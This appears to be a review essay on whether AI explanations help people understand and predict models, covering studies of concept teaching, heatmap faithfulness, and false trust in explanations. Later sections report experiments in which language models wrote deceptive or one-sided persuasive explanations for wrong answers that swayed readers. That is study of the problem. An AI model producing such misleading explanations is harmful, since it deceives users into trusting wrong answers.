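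The researchers first looked for these ideas in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. For a set of positions, the researchers recorded the activations along the continuation it chose and along weaker ones. They then searched for directions that separated the two groups of activations and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

The researchers kept only candidate concepts that could be taught and were new. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions that involved the same concept. To test whether the concept was new, they compared patterns in AlphaZero's activations on its own games with patterns in its activations on human games, and kept the concept if the patterns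 from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better.

Four top grandmasters then took part in three phases:

1. They looked for the best move in a set of positions, without help.
2. They studied those positions again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations.
3. They tried new positions that involved the same concepts.

All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the third phase than in the first, although some improved much more than others. They received no names or definitions for the concepts, so whatever they learned came from examples.

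The result is encouraging, but it has several possible explanations. Four people is a very small sample, and no comparison group practised on unrelated positions. The players may have warmed up, or the last set of positions may have suited them better by chance. They could also have learned something general about AlphaZero, such as that it often plays moves they would normally reject, and that might well have helped them improve without learning any of the concepts.

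### The concept or a familiar neighbour?

To show that a person has learned a model's concept, researchers need cases where that concept and the most similar familiar concept lead to different answers. For example, suppose two people study images that activate the V-shape neuron, and one concludes that it responds to cats and cars while the other concludes that it responds to V shapes.

| Image | "Cats and cars" predicts | "V shapes" predicts |
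|---|---|---|
| A car with a pointed front | Active | Active |
| A beach ball | Inactive | Inactive |
| V-shaped spray from a fireboat | Inactive | Active |
| A cat with a very round face | Active | Inactive |

The first two images don't distinguish between the two ideas, and ordinary tests may consist mostly of such images, so someone who has learned the wrong idea can still score well. If the ideas agree on 90 out of 100 images and the right one gives a score of 100%, the wrong one gives 90%, with every error on the ten images where they disagree.

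A similar test for the chess study would use positions in which AlphaZero's concept supports one move and a familiar principle supports another. It would also need positions where the obvious move is correct, to identify players who had only learned to avoid obvious moves. A comparison group could study AlphaZero's moves for a different concept. Equal improvement in both groups would probably mean that they had learned AlphaZero's general style. There would be much better evidence that players had learned the specific concepts if each group improved mainly on the one it studied.

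Asking people to produce examples would be an even harder test. Tigges and colleagues gave AI agents a test like this, and the agents used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. A grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's concepts should be able to construct a new position where the concept applies, then change one piece so that it no longer does. Researchers could check both positions against the concept's direction in AlphaZero's activations.

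These tests are easiest to design when someone can guess which familiar concept is close to the model's. Otherwise, researchers could describe the unit's concept as well as they can in ordinary words, have a second model predict the unit's activations from the description, and collect the cases where the predictions fail. They could then have one group of people read the description and another study examples, and test both groups on new cases of the same kind. If only the second group got these cases right, that group would have learned something from the examples that the description left out.

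## Do explanations in familiar terms help people predict a model?

A dermatologist who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answer for a new photograph. Many studies of explanations measure something easier, such as how satisfied people are or how often they agree with the model. When researchers do ask people to predict a model's output, they find that explanations help only some people on some tasks, and that people are often wrong about whether an explanation has helped them.

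### How faithful does an explanation need to be?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, set explanations to exact levels of faithfulness and measured how well people could then predict an AI's answers. Chen's theorems imply that people's own knowledge of a task also affects what they learn from an explanation, so the researchers invented a task that nobody could already know anything about. Their 200 participants, all with university degrees, saw lines made of 200 points that drifted up and down at random. The researchers had added a peak or a valley across 30 points somewhere along each line. The supposed AI labelled lines with an added peak "Class A" and lines with an added valley "Class B". The random drift produced bumps of about the same size, so people could not find the added peak or valley by eye.

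A heatmap over each line indicated which part the AI had used. For one group, it covered the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that feature, plus a neighbouring stretch that had no effect on the answer. Even with a correctly placed heatmap, participants still had to work out that the shape under it mattered. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines with feedback, then for another 20 without it, seeing the heatmaps throughout.

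| Share of the true feature that the heatmap covered | Average accuracy without feedback | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It differed little between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They could not tell whether accuracy was lower at 85% than at 100%. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Given how much participants varied, a study would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6.6-point loss.

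The averages hide large differences between participants. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the badly placed ones misled people or gave them no useful information.

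Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used. In the fully faithful group, 23 participants predicted at least 16 of 20 answers correctly. Of these, 12 mentioned peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. The nine probably weren't just lucky, because someone who guesses will score that high only about 0.6% of the time. They may have learned to recognise a shape that they couldn't put into words, or learned to use the heatmap without working out the AI's rule. Someone can therefore pass a forward simulation test and still describe the model incorrectly to a colleague. Conversely, in the 85% faithful group, nine of the 17 participants who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly.

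The experiment used an invented AI that never made a mistake, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. The classifier that relies on rulers in skin photographs is a harder case, because a faithful explanation of it points to something a dermatologist knows is irrelevant.

### Where a model looks and what it responds to

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had earlier run a forward simulation test with real classifiers, six kinds of saliency map and 1,150 people. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. The researchers scored each kind of map by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied with it by the accuracy of people who had studied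 without maps:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{person with maps predicts the model's answer})}{P(\text{person without maps predicts the model's answer})}$$

One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. People who studied Grad-CAM maps of the classifier correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of its answers in three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. On average across the tests, people with maps were 1.34 times as accurate as people without them. On a second task, with leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart, this ratio was 1.13 for the best maps. On a third, where a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no kind of map helped.

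The researchers suggest that saliency maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced a classifier but not what it responded to there. Highlighting the snow is enough to explain the husky classifier, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether their length, width or colour mattered, and both species have ears in the same place. Colin's team found some support for this explanation, since maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes. However, they had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

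They also compared each map's usefulness with its score on a standard faithfulness test, which deletes the highlighted pixels. The scores did not predict which maps helped people. On the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the least useful had the best faithfulness scores. This seems to contradict Baer's finding, but the six kinds of map also differed in how complex they looked, whereas Baer's team changed only the heatmap's position. The deletion test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Both results make sense if a large loss of faithfulness prevents people from learning, while small differences in an automatic score matter less than whether people can read the map.

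### Do concepts do better?

The few experiments that have tested whether concepts fill this gap have not found much benefit, even though concepts seem well suited to it because a phrase such as "pointed ears" describes what the model responded to.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. They designed the training images so that colour and block shape were also clues, and confirmed that the network used both. They then asked people which of five attributes were relevant to the network: legs, colour, block shape, background and posture. One group saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted by the network's answer and confidence. Another saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's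 answer flipped. A third group saw concepts that matrix factorisation had found in the network's activations, each presented as a row of images with regions highlighted.

Among the 192 people whose answers the researchers kept, those with the plain grid were right 80.8% of the time, those with counterfactual images 84.5%, and those with concepts about 32%. Someone who called every attribute relevant would have scored 60%. The comments show that people struggled with the concepts because they expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or legs had mattered.

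These concepts had no names, so they shared a weakness of heatmaps that Sixt's team had designed the animals partly to expose. The result is therefore stronger evidence against highlighting regions than against describing concepts in words. The counterfactual images were not clearly better than the grid overall. They helped people notice that colour mattered (82% compared with 59%), but a faint change in the background led some people to think the background mattered too.

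Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, tested named concepts. They showed 125 people photographs of scenes and asked them to tick which concepts from a list were present. The ticked concepts determined a score for each of four possible scenes, and the scores updated as participants worked. Participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

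Suppose "bedroom" gets 2 points for a bed and 1 for a lamp, while "living room" gets 2 for a sofa and 1.5 for a lamp. A photograph with a bed and a lamp then gets 3 points for "bedroom" and 1.5 for "living room". A person who overlooks the bed counts 1 point for "bedroom" and 1.5 for "living room", so they predict "living room".

| What people saw | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Predictions that matched the model |
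|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images, no concepts | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The figures for concepts are based on which scene scored highest given the concepts each person ticked. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would always give the model's answer, so all the errors came from people's judgements about which concepts were present. People would probably do worse with real explanations, which don't always match the model. With example images, people made nearly as many correct predictions in much less time.

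### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy's team recommends using fewer than 32 concepts, but the methods they examined used between 112 and 1,197. They base this limit mainly on which explanations people preferred. When participants saw how well explanations of different lengths matched the model, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The evidence from the prediction task is weaker. Longer lists took people more time and they recognised a smaller share of the concepts, but prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and the researchers did not test accuracy with more than 32. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

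A short list of concepts can also misdescribe how the model reaches its answer. Ramaswamy's team trained simple classifiers to detect concepts and found that many were harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 (higher means easier to learn), but "bathtub", one of the main concepts in the explanation of that scene, scored 11.1. It therefore seems doubtful that the model recognises a bathroom by first finding a bathtub, even though a person would find that explanation natural.

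Later work has mostly used short lists, but it hasn't settled whether they help people predict a model. *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 people the ten most influential concepts for each class and tested whether they could recognise each concept and describe it in one or two words. Consistent descriptions show that people agree on what a concept is, but not that they know how the model uses it. *ConSim* (2025) tests prediction, but with language models in place of people, which makes it easier to compare many methods. A list of 32 concepts could tire a person but not a language model, so the test may measure how much information an explanation contains rather than how much a person would take from it.

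### Agreement and accuracy as stand-ins for understanding

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied how people work with concept bottleneck models, whose concept values users can edit. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model that assisted them used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. In a separate study, 104 laypeople played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Half of them used a model that was 98.9% accurate on its test images, and the other half used one that was 81.3% accurate.

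Blackjack players who saw the concepts agreed with the model more often than players who saw only its advice (one-tailed $p = 0.036$). They also chose the best move more often (91.0% compared with 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% compared with 78.1% with the weaker one), but this gain was barely significant, and only on a one-tailed test ($p = 0.042$). Editing the concepts was associated with even more agreement but no significant improvement in accuracy. The clinicians who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not.

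Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 29 of the blackjack players' 243 changed the model's answer. The edits generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers mostly stayed as accurate as before or got worse, except with the weaker blackjack model. Koh and colleagues had found large improvements when they simulated corrections to a bottleneck model. Furby's team suspects that people correct the concepts that matter to them, which may have little effect on the model's answer. For example, a clinician might correct "scale" from 0.8 to 0 in the description of a photograph without changing the diagnosis.

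Such an edit could still teach the clinician that "scale" hardly matters to this model. About half of the clinicians' edits looked like this kind of exploration rather than corrections. People also made fewer edits as the studies went on. Furby's team takes this as a sign that they had learned how the model worked, but accepts that the novelty may have worn off. A forward simulation test, in which participants predict the model's answers, could have distinguished learning from fading novelty, but the studies didn't include one.

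Furby and colleagues relied on agreement instead, as a measure of trust, and it is a weak guide to understanding. Two parties who are often right will often agree even if neither knows anything about the other. The clinicians were right about 78% of the time and the model 70%, so with two possible diagnoses and unrelated errors they would have agreed on

$$0.78 \times 0.70 + 0.22 \times 0.30 \approx 0.61$$

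or 61% of the photographs. They actually agreed on about 78%. The difference could mean that the model influenced them, or that both found the same photographs difficult.

Editing makes agreement even harder to interpret, because a person can change the model's answer to match their own. When blackjack players edited concepts, they agreed with the model's original advice 76.7% of the time, nearly as often as when they made no edits (77.1%). Agreement rose to 86.7% only when the researchers also counted advice the model gave after the edits. Some players may have learned from the new advice, but others may have adjusted the sliders until the model recommended the move they already wanted.

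Better accuracy can also be misleading. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. Some received counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict another price. A point counterfactual gives a single value, for example that the prediction would pass a certain threshold if the house had 120 square metres of floor space. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres. Other participants saw scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation.

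When people could see the AI's prediction, those who received intervals estimated the true prices significantly better than those who received no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect. Röber's team describes the improvement with intervals as better understanding of the model. But in the next part of the experiment, participants saw new houses without predictions or explanations and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on either task.

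The intervals may therefore have helped people use a prediction they could see without helping them learn how the AI priced houses. They may also have led people to move their estimates towards the AI's, which would usually have reduced their errors because the AI tended to be more accurate than they were. This would fit the last part of the experiment, where people who had received intervals were more likely to let the AI decide, but only when they could see all the information about the house. Röber and colleagues conclude that little understanding carried over to new cases.

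### Feeling that one understands

People do not reliably know when an explanation has helped them. Baer's team found that participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy when heatmaps were less faithful. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where average accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% agreed.

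The participants' answers to five questions about the explanations correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but at most weakly with their accuracy in predicting the AI's answers (up to 0.24). With fully faithful heatmaps, the correlations with accuracy were higher (0.28 to 0.43), but they were still close to zero among participants who predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly. The subgroups were small, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who had failed to understand the AI could not tell how badly they were doing.

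Explanations that contain no information can also feel acceptable. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, with "actionable" ones that people could apply to the task. The actionable group made the smallest errors and improved most between practice and testing. The placebic group did worst on both measures, behind even people who received no explanation. Satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly between the groups ($p = 0.099$), but a further test did not show that the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfying. A satisfaction questionnaire would probably have missed much of the difference in performance.

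*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested a proposal to make technical explanations friendlier by adding text. In the experiment, 128 people saw seven charts and heatmaps that explained AI predictions, once on their own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text said what the model did, how to read the image and what it showed in this case. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain in understanding appeared for all seven images and was larger among people who had rarely used explanation tools.

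The gain in trust closely followed the gain in perceived understanding. Truss's team points out that the text may have helped people understand the image, or it may have created an illusion of understanding by making the model's decision sound logical. The team did not test whether participants could answer factual questions about the model, predict its outputs or notice its errors, so the results fit either explanation.

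The texts also did more than translate the images. One, which accompanied a heatmap of a circuit board, added that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them predict which boards it will reject. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the texts, even though the texts added several paragraphs to each page, and the difference was not significant. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the image, or they may have skimmed the text. A forward simulation test on new cases, with the text hidden, would show whether people who felt they understood more had learned more.

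### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because some use tasks that people can already do. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who knows the correct answers can predict 90% of its outputs without knowing how it works, so an explanation can improve their predictions only slightly. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict a model's answers for beer reviews and news articles, and chose examples on which the model's accuracy was between 80% and 90%. Readers who ignored the explanation and classified each text correctly would have scored about as high. Colin's team avoided this problem by making the classifiers wrong on half of the husky and fox photographs, so that recognizing the animal did not help people predict the output.

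Baer's team went further and removed prior knowledge altogether. This makes their experiment the cleanest test of faithfulness, but familiar concepts are supposed to draw on prior knowledge. A dermatologist who reads "ragged border" can recall hundreds of ragged borders. Nobody has comparable experience with the lines in Baer's experiment, so we can't tell from their results how much familiar terms would help or mislead an expert.

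It also matters whether people can see the explanation while they predict. If an explanation gives away the model's answer, people can predict it perfectly without learning anything that applies to the next case, so Colin's team hid the maps during testing. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people predicted an AI's answers about mushrooms. Those who checked attributes against thresholds one at a time, as in a decision tree, were right 74.6% of the time with the explanation in view and 63.2% without it. Those who relied on which attributes were most important did not clearly benefit from seeing the explanation; they were right 49.4% of the time with it and 56.1% without it. How useful an explanation appears can therefore depend on whether people see it during the test and how they reason.

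Studies that use several measures often get conflicting results. Baer's team describes an experiment by Kares and colleagues that compared three kinds of saliency map using people's ratings, their performance on objective tasks and automatic scores. Which map came out best depended on the type of measure. Some newer studies test different abilities separately. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), for example, asks people eight questions about how a model works and another eight about where it makes errors.

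Many samples are also too small to support a finding of "no effect", especially when the participants are experts. Furby's clinicians were almost equally accurate whether or not they edited concepts, but the two groups had only seven and five people. Given the spread in their results, editing could have raised or lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points without the study detecting it.

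## When does a believable explanation lead people to trust a wrong answer?

Most people who use an AI model see its answer and must decide whether to accept it, without ever trying to predict it. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer as easy to accept as a right one.

A believable explanation can persuade in several ways. It may agree with what the reader already believes. It may contain fluent prose or precise numbers, which the reader takes as signs of a competent system. Or the reader may find a claim easier to believe simply because it comes with reasons. Most experiments mix these effects, though a few come close to isolating one.

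### Agreement with what an expert believes

Han and colleagues asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt. For each classifier, participants saw one image with a highlighted region and an "F-score" between 0 and 1. The score measures faithfulness, the share of slightly altered inputs on which a simple model built from the explanation gives the same or nearly the same output as the classifier. The researchers set the scores to extreme values, such as 0.05 or 0.95, and placed the highlight either where an expert would look or somewhere irrelevant.

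The researchers also controlled which group had expertise in each task. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species, the viceroy. Neither group was taught the third task, telling pneumonia from air around the lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do. Participants rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

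| Who judged what | Gain from belief match, high F-score | Gain from belief match, low F-score | Gain from high F-score, highlight matches belief | Gain from high F-score, highlight irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
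| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Experts trusted a classifier significantly more in every comparison when the highlight matched their beliefs. Doctors rated the classifier 1.11 points higher when the highlight fell on the relevant part of the lung, even when its F-score was only 0.05. A highlight with a score that low contains almost no information about the classifier, so its position shouldn't have affected their trust. One doctor wrote that seeing the right area highlighted was "more important than any F value stats".

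Laypeople's trust tended to follow the F-score, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons was significant after correction for the study's 36 tests, and the students hardly reacted to either feature of the X-ray explanations. One student used the score because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". The researchers had supplied the score and taught participants to read it, and following such a score is easier than noticing for oneself that an explanation is unfaithful. It is also unclear who the laypeople were. The paper reports keeping only those who misclassified all four images, but its statistics imply that about 20 of the 22 doctors remained in the butterfly task, when only one in 16 would be expected to get all four wrong by guessing.

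The groups were small, and the classifiers were made up. Han's team also told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate, and nobody saw one make a mistake. The experiment therefore measures what affects experts' trust in a model, but not how often that trust leads them to accept a wrong answer. In Chen's income experiment, where people judged individual predictions, highlighting the feature they expected had only a small effect on agreement.

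### Fluency and numbers as signs of competence

In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) varied only the style of a system's explanations. They showed videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves. One gave reasons in chatty, human-sounding English, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabeled numbers. The numbers were the algorithm's estimates of how useful each possible move would be. They could not show why one move was better than another, and the researchers did not tell participants what they meant.

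The AI students had the most confidence in the robot that gave reasons. They ranked the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent than the one that just announced its moves, even though they found the numbers harder to understand. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, but they didn't know what the numbers were. The laypeople had less confidence in the robot that showed numbers than in the other two, but did not rank it as less intelligent. Some of them were impressed because they couldn't understand its output. One wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

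Because the robots behaved identically, only the style of explanation could have produced these differences. However, participants had to rank the robots without ties and never had to decide whether to rely on one. Numbers may also impress people most when they have nothing else to judge by, since Han's doctors gave little weight to the F-score when they could judge the anatomy.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied trust in wrong answers. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions from fields such as medicine, business and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and indicated what they based it on.

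| Main basis for trust | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.253$). When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers much less. Explanations with citations or statistics generally earned more trust than those without, and a neutral tone earned more trust than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are most persuasive when they resemble expert communication.

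The explanations may not have raised anyone's trust. People who rely on an explanation mostly don't know the answer, and they might have rated an answer without an explanation the same way. The experiment can't rule this out because every participant saw explanations. The average rating of 4.5 is also only slightly above the middle of the scale.

### Claims gain credibility when someone explains them

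In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict on the headline and the participant could revise the rating. In half the conditions, the AI gave only a verdict, such as "This is false". In the other half, it also gave reasons, which GPT-3 wrote by completing the sentence "This is false because…" or "This is true because…". Some verdicts were deliberately wrong.

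Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points ($p = 0.009$) and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 ($p = 0.0001$). The verdicts alone therefore caused most of the change in belief, and the explanations made that change a little over 40% larger.

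People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by bare verdicts, but trust in AI did not significantly change the additional effect of the explanations. This suggests that an explanation, unlike a bare verdict, gives even readers who doubt the source some reason to believe the claim.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content might be responsible. Another possible reason is that people who already believe a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation agrees with them, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees.

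The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid if its verdict would not follow even if everything in it were true. Invalid deceptive explanations produced significantly less belief than valid ones for false headlines ($p = 0.02$), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines ($p = 0.13$). Some readers evidently noticed when the reasons didn't support the verdict, but this would not help them detect a valid argument from false premises.

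People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation ($p = 0.02$). Fan's participants, by contrast, did better when they relied on what they knew, but they could choose whether to do so for each question. Feeling informed about a topic is also different from knowing whether a particular headline is true.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) found that arguments can sway people's judgments even on questions of common sense. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for this answer (bedrooms are private and quiet) and one against it (many people share a bedroom). Neither argument adds evidence about the person in the question. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of right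 and wrong answers, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), and compared them with ratings from an earlier study that showed no arguments.

| Arguments shown | Social questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap | General questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
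| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

People rated wrong answers as more plausible when they saw arguments for them, but rated right answers as less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues at length that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is at most plausible. The drop may also occur because ratings near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers shrank in every condition, so on average the arguments made people worse at telling them apart.

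In an earlier study, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked people how convincing they found the second-best answers to 500 common-sense questions, before and after reading a language model's case for them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's. The larger rise for GPT-4 does not establish that it was the most persuasive. The answers were the same for all three models, but the ratings before any explanation differed by up to 0.78, which suggests that the raters differed. The answers GPT-4 explained also still had the lowest average rating afterwards. An automatic check by another model found selective evidence in 67–79% of the explanations, but Ajwani and colleagues did not compare this with explanations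 of right answers, which may select evidence just as often.

*From Plausible to Actionable* cites the studies by Palta, Fan and Ajwani as evidence that when a language model explains its own answer, people often find the explanation persuasive even if the answer is wrong. But in all three, the researchers chose the answer and asked a model to defend it. Ajwani's team told the models to convince the audience. The results show that language models can write persuasive cases for wrong answers, which is somewhat different from showing how people respond when a model explains its own mistake.

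### Real mistakes with real reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on a model's genuine mistakes. They recruited high-school graduates, who would understand the vocabulary of a hard science problem but usually couldn't solve it. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

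The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a model is right with probability $q$, and people accept a fraction $a$ of its right answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-q)\,b}{q\,a + (1-q)\,b}$$

Here $q$ is 0.5. People who saw only the answers accepted about 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, so false trust was $0.54/(0.60 + 0.54) \approx 47\%$. If they accepted answers at the same rates but the model were right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9%. The measure therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how people judge its answers.

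| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

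Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a milder conclusion. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments come closest to persuading without informing, because they were the only explanations that raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

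These differences are also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation is roughly one standard error. The effect of traces on right answers is larger, at about two standard errors. But both calculations overstate the precision because they treat judgements by the same person as independent.

Before seeing each answer, participants indicated whether they could solve the problem. The results varied a good deal with what they chose.

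| What people saw | "I know the answer": correct judgements / false trust | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
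| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who thought they knew the answer judged best with no explanation, and two-sided arguments seem to have confused them. Few people were in this group, so the first column is the least reliable. Those who might have solved the problem did best with two-sided arguments. Without an explanation, those who couldn't solve it did worse than chance. They did slightly better with the trace than with two-sided arguments, and a one-sided argument helped them least.

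People's helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to an explanation's value. They most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer (83.0%), although another model had written it afterwards. They rated the actual reasoning trace as helpful only 56.5% of the time. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged correctly more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7% versus 55.8%). A muddled trace may be a sign that the model has gone wrong, which a tidier explanation would hide.

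### Reading an explanation of a model as a fact about the world

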